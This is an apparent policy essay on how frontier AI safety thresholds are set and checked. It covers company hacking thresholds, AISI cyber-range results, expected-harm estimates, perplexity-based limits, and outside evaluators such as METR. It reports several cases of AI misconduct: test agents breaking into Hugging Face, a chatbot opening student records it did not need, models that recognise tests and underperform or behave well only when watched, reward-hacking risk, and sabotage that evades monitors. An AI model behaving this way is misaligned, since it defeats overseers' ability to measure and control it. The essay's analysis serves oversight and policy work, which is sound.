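Five well-known cases can show that some of these conditions aren't enough on their own, but they can't prove that any is essential. Chemical companies shared a damaged reputation after Bhopal, for example, but Responsible Care still had no clear effect on pollution. The Volkswagen case also shows that repeating a test is of little use unless the regulator can vary it.

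The bank and Boeing cases also show that a government can set the threshold itself and still not control its effect. In both, the official threshold stayed the same, but the company controlled a technical judgement that determined how it applied. A government ban on AI models that give novices "substantial" help with a bioweapon would have the same weakness if each developer decided what counted as substantial.

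Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) recommends that policymakers encourage those who know most about AI to set standards for what is harmful, how to detect it and how to protect against it. It also recommends government supervision, audits and penalties. The cases support asking industry experts how to detect a danger. They give less support to letting those experts decide what counts as harmful, because only the boiler engineers had much say over acceptable risk, and their code became binding only after state legislatures adopted it.

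#### How AI companies compare

The consequences of an AI failure fall mostly on the company responsible. The export controls of June 2026 took only Anthropic's models off the market, and its rivals may have gained customers. A catastrophe would probably hurt every developer, but unlike nuclear operators, AI developers don't have to pay for one another's accidents. If a law made five developers share the damages equally, a $10 billion accident at one would cost each of the other four $2 billion, which would give them all a strong reason to ask one another difficult questions about safety.

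Peer inspection would be harder for AI companies to copy. Nuclear operators mostly served different regions, ran similar reactors and had few trade secrets to protect, so they could lend one another inspectors. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's training methods would learn things very valuable to OpenAI. Specialist evaluators avoid this problem, but under the September 2026 accord the companies choose and pay their own auditors. Developers' internal safety teams are in much the same position as Boeing's authorised representatives, but lack the formal duty to the government that those representatives had.

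Outsiders may hear late about even obvious AI failures, such as a model breaking into another company's computers. August (2026) writes in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* that teams inside OpenAI saw warning signs for weeks before anyone outside knew that its test agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. August, who audits AI systems, also describes a university chatbot that opened students' personal records without needing them. Engineers fixed the fault but made no official record because no rule required one. Dangerous advice may leave even less evidence, since someone who uses a chatbot to plan an attack has no reason to report it.

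August wants developers to register frontier models before deployment, report incidents by a legal deadline, and undergo independent audits of both test environments and released products. These measures would make failures more visible and inspectors more independent without requiring the government to write the tests.

Redoing companies' tests is probably the condition governments could improve fastest. The European Commission can already test a model itself, and American officials have tested models that developers shared with them. Governments would not need to repeat every test. If one in ten of a company's test results were badly wrong, a government that redid ten tests chosen at random would have a 65% chance of finding at least one bad result. Redoing twenty would raise that chance to 88%.

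That calculation assumes that a second test would reveal the error. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise the emissions test, but AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use without anyone programming them to. A government evaluator who reran the developer's own test might therefore get the same reassuring result, even if the developer had been honest.

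## How is a safety threshold turned into a test with a number?

To turn a safety threshold into a test, somebody has to decide which ability the threshold refers to, estimate how much harm that ability would do, and find a task that only a model with the ability can finish. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tries to do this for hacking, biological weapons and automated AI research, starting from the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The wording of those policies differs so much that an outsider can't easily tell which company is strictest. The paper finds a usable test for hacking and a measure of speed for AI research, but no number for biology.

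### How the companies word their hacking thresholds

| Company | Hacking threshold in its main safety policy | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | Nothing |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | A predicted outcome |
| OpenAI, "High" | Automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | An ability |
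| OpenAI, "Critical" | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal | An ability |

Anthropic's 2025 policy listed hacking as a possible danger but deferred setting a threshold for it. The company dropped the category in February 2026, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has no entry for it. Anthropic's separate framework for complying with California's law does sort models into tiers for cyberattacks, so Anterola and colleagues' conclusion that Anthropic has no cyber threshold is a little too strong.

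To apply its threshold, Google DeepMind has to forecast who would use the model, how often they would attack and how much damage they would do. OpenAI's thresholds depend on what the model can do, which a tester can observe. Suppose a model can break into well-defended networks but only twenty vetted security firms can use it. It would meet OpenAI's "High" threshold, while Google DeepMind could argue that it adds little expected harm.

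Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, from April 2026, added levels that trigger an assessment before a model reaches the main threshold, according to the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting its own framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The differences had practical effects in April 2026. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High", added safeguards and started an access programme for trusted users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the same simulated attack, but Anthropic's policy required no response because it set no threshold for the model to cross.

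A threshold stated in words is not enough either. In the safety documentation for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic conceded that, read literally, its upper threshold for biological and chemical weapons covered "many models already", because they gave "significant help" to people working on new weapons. Anthropic did not treat the threshold as crossed because it considered the literal reading a poor match for the danger it had in mind, and it revised the wording in May. It may well have been right about the danger, but it decided what the words meant only after testing the model.

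### From attacks to dollars

Anterola and colleagues wanted a common unit for comparing thresholds like these, and chose expected harm. For each kind of attack, they multiply three quantities:

**expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success**

For each kind of attack, the harm that AI adds is the harm calculated with AI minus the harm without it. Adding these differences across all kinds of attack gives the total added harm for the model.

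Ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment, are one example. Anterola and colleagues assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, half of which succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. They then assume that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would lead to 10% more attempts, and that 60% of the additional ones would succeed. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. Doing the same for nine other kinds of cybercrime brings the total added harm to $67.9 billion.

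This calculation applies the higher success rate only to the additional attacks. If existing criminals also used the model and their success rate rose from 50% to 60%, there would be 33,000 successful attacks a year instead of 25,000. AI would then add $32 billion from this kind of attack alone.

Anterola and colleagues also multiply the total by an estimate of how much of the danger remains under each release condition. Public access through a programming interface counts as 1. Open weights count as 2, because users can copy the model and strip out its safeguards. For vetted access, the multiplier ranges from 0.001 for unskilled criminals, who would rarely pass an identity check, to 0.09 for government hackers, who could pose as legitimate customers.

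| Release condition | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with a limit of $1 billion a year. To stay below it, a company's identity checks, monitoring and other safeguards would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows (1 ÷ 67.9). This target is useful because an auditor could try to measure how many criminals get past each safeguard. The calculation does not show that any company's vetted access meets the target.

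### What the $67.9 billion rests on

Anterola and colleagues took only the starting total from outside research, an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They then chose the number of attempts, the success rates and the damage for ten kinds of attack so that the harm added up to $500 billion. They also assumed the increase in attempts and the release multipliers, and they cite no source for the multipliers. They are open about these choices and call the figures illustrative.

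They rely most on the simpler finding that public release adds more than $1 billion a year. Even if the starting total is only $100 billion, the model adds $13.6 billion. But the $1 billion limit is only 0.2% of $500 billion, so almost any assumption about criminals using AI will produce an estimate above it.

Anterola and colleagues also leave out the benefit to defenders, who can use the same models to find and fix flaws. If defenders used AI to reduce existing cybercrime by 14%, they would cancel out the whole $67.9 billion. Nobody knows whether they will, but 14% is not far-fetched compared with the 10% to 20% increases that Anterola and colleagues assume for the most common attacks.

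The calculation also does little to separate the most dangerous models from weaker ones. About 73% of the total comes from phishing, simple malware and other crimes that need little skill. Under these assumptions, a model that never finished the simulated attack would still add about $49.9 billion, and GPT-5.5 would add $55.9 billion. Both figures are far above the $1 billion limit, so anyone who took the limit seriously would also have had to object to the public release of much weaker models.

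The $1 billion figure comes from California's definition of a catastrophe, where it refers to damage from a single incident. Anterola and colleagues compare it with a year's total, and they acknowledge the difference. Most of their total comes from crimes that cost between $10,000 and $550,000 each.

No legislature has chosen $1 billion a year as the tolerable amount of added cybercrime, and better crime statistics wouldn't show whether it is the right limit.

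### Finishing a simulated attack

Anterola and colleagues propose a test that is much simpler than the harm model, and they say it would stand even if their dollar figures changed. It uses The Last Ones, a simulated company network that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built. The Decoder reports that the network has about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it, according to The Decoder.

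Under the proposed common floor, a company would have to strengthen its safeguards if its model ever completed all 32 steps without help. Reaching this threshold would not by itself forbid a release. Every company would use the same software setup and the same budget of 100 million tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. Companies could still set stricter thresholds.

| Model | Released | Average steps finished | Full completions |
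|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7, with a tenth of the budget | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

Anterola and colleagues chose "any completion" over a figure such as 5% because no model had finished before 2026, so the first success marked a real change. They also thought a line between none and some would be easier to defend than a particular percentage. With this floor, both OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to act in April.

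The token budget a test allows is part of the threshold. In AISI's tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of the gains levelling off. A model that fails every time at 100 million tokens might succeed at a billion, which a well-funded attacker could afford.

The floor also covers only attacks that a model carries out alone. Claude Opus 4.6 finished half the steps on average and scored zero, although that much help might still be useful to a competent criminal. The test is also easier than OpenAI's "High" threshold suggests. AISI describes The Last Ones as a small and weakly defended network, while OpenAI's threshold refers to targets that are "reasonably hardened". A model could therefore cross the common floor before it met that part of OpenAI's definition, which is probably an advantage for a minimum that is supposed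 to trigger extra care.

### Lucky and unlucky runs

Anterola and colleagues added a statistical condition so that one lucky run would not decide the result. Testers calculate a confidence interval, which is a range of true success rates that fit the results reasonably well. The floor applies only if the bottom of this range is above zero.

This condition is the same as requiring at least one success, so it gives no protection against a lucky run. A model whose true success rate is zero never succeeds, so a single success rules out zero. The usual 95% interval starts at about 0.25% with one success in ten runs, and at about 0.0025% with one in a thousand, which is still above zero.

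To guard against luck, a rule would have to require the bottom of the range to exceed some higher figure. If that figure were 5%, a model would need three successes in ten runs to cross the threshold. Mythos Preview would cross it with six. GPT-5.5 would not cross it with the two successes that OpenAI reported, but it would with the three in ten that AISI found, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Someone would also have to defend the choice of 5%, an argument Anterola and colleagues hoped to avoid.

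This protection may not be desirable, because an attacker can try again after a failure. If each attempt costs $100 and one in twenty succeeds, a successful attack costs $2,000 on average, which is cheap for breaking into a company's systems. A model that succeeds only occasionally may therefore be dangerous enough to warrant better safeguards.

Missing a model that succeeds only occasionally is the bigger problem. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). Testers would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

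| True success rate | Chance of no success in 10 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 |

The early results are therefore less reassuring than they look. Anterola and colleagues list the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 as below 5% because it failed all ten runs, but ten runs are too few to show that. A model that succeeded 26% of the time would still fail all ten about one time in twenty.

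They do want testers to fix the number of runs in advance, which would prevent a company from stopping as soon as the results look good. But a company that fixed it at three would have only a 14% chance of catching a model that succeeds 5% of the time, so it matters who chooses the number. More runs also help only if the model performs to its full ability, since a model that detects the test and deliberately underperforms could fail all 59 runs.

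### Why biology got no number

Anterola and colleagues applied the same formula to biological weapons but could not fill it in, because sophisticated biological attacks have almost never happened in modern times. Experts can estimate how likely an attacker would be to succeed, but they have almost no outcomes to check their estimates against. For cyberattacks, police reports, surveys and insurance claims give at least a rough idea of how often attacks happen and what they cost, so researchers can correct a bad estimate.

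There is also no biological equivalent of The Last Ones. Anterola and colleagues found no test that was still hard for the best models, had been validated by other groups, and covered the whole process from plan to attack. On one test of practical virology knowledge, the best models score about 52% and human experts about 22%, but answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it.

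The closest candidates are Anthropic's trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a longer task. People who used Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and with Claude Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97. Anthropic had set a ratio of 2 as its warning level. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Claude Opus 4.5. Nobody outside the company can repeat the trials. They were small, and Anthropic published no margins of error, so both the rise and the fall could be due to chance.

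Anterola and colleagues therefore describe only what a future floor might look like. Panels of experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage of an attack, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The floor would count help only at the stages that need physical materials or hands-on skill, because models already do very well at the informational stages and Anterola and colleagues think further gains there would not change an attack's overall chance of success.

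That last step doesn't follow from their formula, which multiplies the chances of success at each stage. If an attacker has a 20% chance of getting the information right and a 1% chance of managing the laboratory work, the overall chance is 0.2%. If a model raises the first figure to 80%, the overall chance rises to 0.8%, which is still low but four times as high as before. For an attack that would kill a million people, expected deaths per attempt rise from 2,000 to 8,000. Informational help stops mattering only when attackers would almost certainly have got the information right without the model.

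### How fast is too fast?

For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues proposed a threshold based on the speed of progress instead of expected harm. A company would cross it if its models improved at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. They abandoned expected harm because, although faster research might make every other danger arrive sooner, nobody can list the ways it could go wrong and assign a probability to each.

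The figure of five comes from OpenAI, whose threshold is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. Anterola and colleagues reconcile the two by counting the progress gained beyond the normal rate. A company that moves at twice the normal speed for a year gains twelve extra months of progress. A company that moves at five times the normal speed for three months gains four extra months of progress in each of them, which also adds up to twelve.

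One measure of progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On Anthropic's version of the index, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 and Mythos Preview scored 161 about four and a half months later. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, about 2.7 times the earlier rate of 16.4 and well short of five times.

An advantage of this test is that outsiders can calculate the result from published scores and release dates. But the two thresholds match only for those periods. A company that kept up four times the normal speed for a whole year would gain three additional years of progress, three times as much as Anthropic's threshold requires, without ever crossing the proposed threshold. When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold, it was relying on an expected doubling, which would not have counted toward the common floor.

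Anterola and colleagues wanted a minimum that all three companies had already accepted in some form, so they used the least demanding version. This makes agreement easier but may set the threshold too high to give much warning. The test is also backward-looking, like any measure based on benchmarks.

### Overtaken in months

Anterola and colleagues published their proposal on 20 July 2026, three months after models had first completed The Last Ones. AISI was by then working on harder networks. On 1 December, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on the hardest so far. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

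| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

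The result is limited evidence about real attacks. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so members of the public would not get the same performance. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A company with alert defenders might have stopped some of these attacks.

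AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra despite that rating. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a "Critical" model, both during development and after release, and OpenAI decides whether they reduce the risk sufficiently.

Zero Energy was too hard for one model and too easy for the next. A single network like this mainly shows whether a model has passed one level of difficulty. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve attempts suggest a true success rate of at least about 78%, but they don't show how much harder a network it could break into. A test with tasks of many difficulties can show how far a model has advanced. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of the security firm's 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol,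 so the test can still measure further improvement.

Models become too capable for a test in about the time it takes to build a harder one. According to The National CIO Review's *AI Just Surpassed Every Cybersecurity Benchmark Experts Were Tracking*, AISI estimated by February 2026 that performance on cyber tasks was doubling every 4.7 months, and the models released that April exceeded the estimate. At that rate, performance roughly doubles during the five months it takes to build a network like Zero Energy.

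The Last Ones may remain useful for testing open-weight models even though the leading closed models have passed it. The Decoder reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, did about as well on it as Claude Opus 4.5, which never finished it in 15 runs. If a model like this completed the test for the first time, the result would still be informative, as long as the developers saw it before publishing the weights.

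## What should engineers decide about testing, and who should check them?

Engineers who work with a model every day should design most of its tests, because they know things about it that outsiders rarely see. But their choices can determine whether the model passes, and most of them work for the company that wants to release it. Someone outside the company therefore needs enough access to repeat the tests and challenge the results.

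### Choices that depend on knowing the model

Two engineers can give a model the same tasks and get different results if they set it up differently. In a comparison that Anthropic published in December 2026, for example, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. But *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's model in its public one. A limit of 178 would stop Fable and allow Astra, although a better setup for Astra might close the whole gap.

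The tools a model uses during a test can matter just as much. Suppose a company will add safeguards if a model solves at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks, and the model solves 45. Someone who read only the summary would conclude that the model fell short, but an engineer who reads the logs finds that the program the model used to run its code crashed during ten of the failures. If the model solves five of those ten once the program works, it reaches the threshold.

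The computing budget limits how many times a model can attempt each task. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each task on a single attempt, it should solve about 20 of the 100 tasks with one attempt each, 49 with three and 59 with four, so the fourth attempt takes it over the threshold. Whether four attempts are realistic depends on what each one costs an attacker and whether a failure would alert the victim, and security engineers know far more about that than legislators.

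A model is hardest to test when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model misuses passwords in 10% of real tasks but never when it suspects a test, and it suspects a test in 80 of 100 trials. Testers would expect to see two cases of misuse in the 100 trials, a rate of 2%, so a company with a limit of 5% would pass the model. If engineers can identify the 20 trials in which the model suspected nothing, they will find the same two cases and a rate of 10%. To do this, they have to read the model's reasoning or examine its internal activity, and they may still miss suspicions that the model never wrote down.

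### Choices that expertise does not settle

Some choices are only partly technical, such as how many successes in ten runs should count as crossing a threshold. Engineers can calculate how likely a model is to cross it if one success is required, or if three are. Choosing between the two also depends on whether it is worse to delay a harmless model or to release a dangerous one, which engineers can't calculate.

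Engineers also have no special authority to decide whose harm counts. A bank might fix a software flaw within a day of a model finding it, while a small hospital might take months. People in a country where the company sells nothing could catch a virus that its model helped to design. An engineer can estimate how likely these harms are, but most people exposed to them had no part in choosing the engineer.

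OpenAI's leaders seem to accept this division, at least for the most capable systems. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in November 2026 that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They also proposed a way to measure it, which started a public argument with Anthropic.

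### The dispute over a common yardstick

In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that labs could not responsibly keep building stronger models at full speed for long because none had good enough ways to align and monitor the models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Pachocki (2026) suggested that companies compare their models by perplexity and gave OpenAI's own figures.

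Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If the N tokens that actually come next had probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

**perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N]**

Suppose a passage has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 40%. The average of −ln p is 0.80, and the perplexity is e^0.80, or about 2.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm, 0.80 here, which they also call the loss.

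Engineers measure perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for doing tasks well. Perplexity therefore gives an early warning, before the model has learned to act as an agent. Developers can also keep using it after models have solved every problem in an ordinary benchmark.

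#### OpenAI's figures

The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR staff found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. OpenAI's unreleased November model was already at 0.732. At the faster rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months, instead of the 17 months it would have taken at the older rate. Companies that want a limit in that range therefore don't have long to agree on one.

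The data cover only 13 models, which OpenAI measured on text from its own codebase. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the graph's shape might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubted this but noted that OpenAI had acknowledged how little text it used.

Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet an agreed milestone. One example of a milestone is finding a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Altman and Brockman then backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November. Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a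 company that broke the rules.

#### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Kaplan's clearest evidence comes from OpenAI's models. The table combines OpenAI's losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, as 机器之心 reports them.

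| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities" but no upper bound. A safety limit needs an upper bound because it is meant to ensure that a model is not too capable.

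A cap on loss might still slow progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that when perplexity stays the same, the capability scores of open-weight reasoning models rise 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. At that rate, a capped industry would need about two years to make the progress it would otherwise make in one. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, especially if a cap pushed companies to put all their effort into reinforcement learning. But people who mainly want more time would consider halving the pace of progress a considerable success.

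Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the measure. A developer could change the last part of pretraining, or train on a slightly different objective, so that the loss looks worse while the finished model is just as good. Customers never see the loss, so this would barely hurt the developer. 机器之心 explains that a company could lower its score on a test of the finished model only by selling a worse product or misreporting the results.

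A developer could also test the finished model badly. With weak tools, a small budget or a poor prompt, a capable model gets a low score without anyone reporting a false number. Kaplan's preferred measure can therefore be gamed too, unless someone else checks the elicitation.

The last objection is about safety. If companies can't improve pretraining, they may rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of doing what its developers want. Kaplan compared four Claude models that went through reinforcement learning at the same time. Their scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. This suggests that stronger pretraining may make models easier to align. But Fable also seemed the most aware of being tested, so it may just have been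 the best at behaving well during tests. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

OpenAI has the opposite worry. Models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve too. Neither company has published enough data to show which danger is greater.

#### Can companies even compare their numbers?

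The companies' losses per token are on different scales. Manheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, giving it the same probability and therefore the same total loss of 104. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.52. A limit that prohibited losses below 0.70 would exclude the second model but not the first.

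Engineers could fix this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens. The companies would also have to use the same text and keep it out of their training data. A government institute could hold a secret collection of new text and measure every company's models on it.

Kaplan wants to keep loss as an early warning and add a score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki had already allowed for "other measurements", so their positions are closer than the headlines suggested. Anthropic's November model, which scored 186.3, would be the first of the models with published scores to reach a limit based on the Epoch index, so Kaplan's proposal does not obviously favour Anthropic.

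The exchange took 12 days, and outsiders now know much more about what loss can and can't measure. Agreeing on the milestone will be harder. If monitors catch 99% of a model's sabotage attempts and the model makes 1,000 attempts a year, ten will succeed. Engineers can work on measuring the catch rate, but they can't determine by measurement whether ten successful attempts a year is acceptable.

### Why engineers should have a large role

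Joshua Achiam, who has worked on safety at OpenAI, has argued that safety advocates failed to produce usable technical standards. This is a fair criticism of much of the field. Even the most careful attempt to harmonise company thresholds produced no numerical threshold for biology, and legislators in 2026 had few finished standards they could copy into law.

Advocates have an excuse, though, because the companies held much of the information that advocates needed. Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, disclosed only in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 operations to train. California and New York use 10^26 as their trigger, so their laws may not cover some of the most capable models. Anthropic had been asking for a trigger of 10^25 since June, 机器之心 reports, but outsiders had generally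 overestimated how much computing power its models needed.

This is a strong reason to involve engineers before a rule is final. They can often tell lawmakers that a proxy has stopped working long before anyone else notices. It is also a reason to require disclosure, since the public should not have to wait for a founder to post the information.

Many engineers want governments to do more. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies, with help from two nonprofits, published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement to the US government that 1,386 employees have signed. According to *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026), they wanted the government's help in gaining time to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. They blamed competition between companies and countries for making safety work and coordination harder.

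The signatories' warning is more credible because they know the technology well and many of them would probably lose money if its development slowed down. But 1,386 signatures can't show what most AI employees think, and the signatories were asking for outside help, not for authority to set the limits themselves. Mink reports in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that Pachocki similarly wants voluntary commitments to become mandatory standards that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce.

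### Jobs, shares and three dismissals

An honest engineer at an AI company may still find it hard to judge the company's model impartially. Suppose the engineer owns $2 million of the company's shares, and a three-month delay in release would reduce their value by 5%. Reading an ambiguous test as a failure, and so causing the delay, would cost the engineer $100,000. Boeing's authorised representatives, who were also paid by the company they were checking, reported similar pressures.

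Employees also depend on their managers for their jobs. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press covered the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

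The researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the policies. Companies need to protect some secrets, and a safety researcher could break a reasonable rule. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious. Someone who finds a worrying result won't know exactly what they're allowed to share, so keeping quiet will seem safer.

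Companies could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing, before an evaluation starts, on what staff may share with the evaluator. Giving the evaluator its own access to the model and the test records would be better still, because the public would then depend less on employees being willing to risk their jobs.

### Who can check the engineers?

Government institutes, outside evaluators and auditors can all check a company's work, but they are good at different things.

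| Checker | What it can best establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Government institute, such as AISI or CAISI | Whether a model has a dangerous ability, including in areas that involve classified information | Limited staff, and exposure to political pressure |
| Outside evaluator, such as METR | Whether the company's tests and reasoning support its conclusion | Usually needs the company's permission for access |
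| Auditor | Whether the company followed its own policy or another stated standard | Has little to offer if the standard is weak |

An auditor could confirm that a company ran all the tests it promised but not notice that the prompts were poor. An evaluator would be more likely to notice, but might not know what a hostile government could do with the model. The September 2026 accord lets companies choose either an auditor or an evaluator, but they probably need both for a frontier model.

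#### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic is a good recent example of what outside evaluators can find. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. In a review published on 20 October, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. METR gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

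The reason a model is safe matters as much as the conclusion that it is. If its training worked, its successor may well be safe too, but if it is safe because it is not very capable, that reason will stop holding as models improve. Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 175.8 on the company's index in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. By the time METR published its review, Anthropic already had a considerably more capable model than the ones METR had reviewed.

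METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report. These examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, but readers of the public version got too favourable an impression of the monitoring.

In November METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the increase. The public again saw little of the evidence, because Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative.

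Publishing everything would be a mistake if it helped other developers speed up. But the company whose claims are under review should not make the final decision about what the public sees. A government institute could read the full version and state publicly whether the omitted parts would change a reasonable reader's conclusion. It could do this in one sentence, without revealing how to train a better model.

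#### What evaluators are asking for

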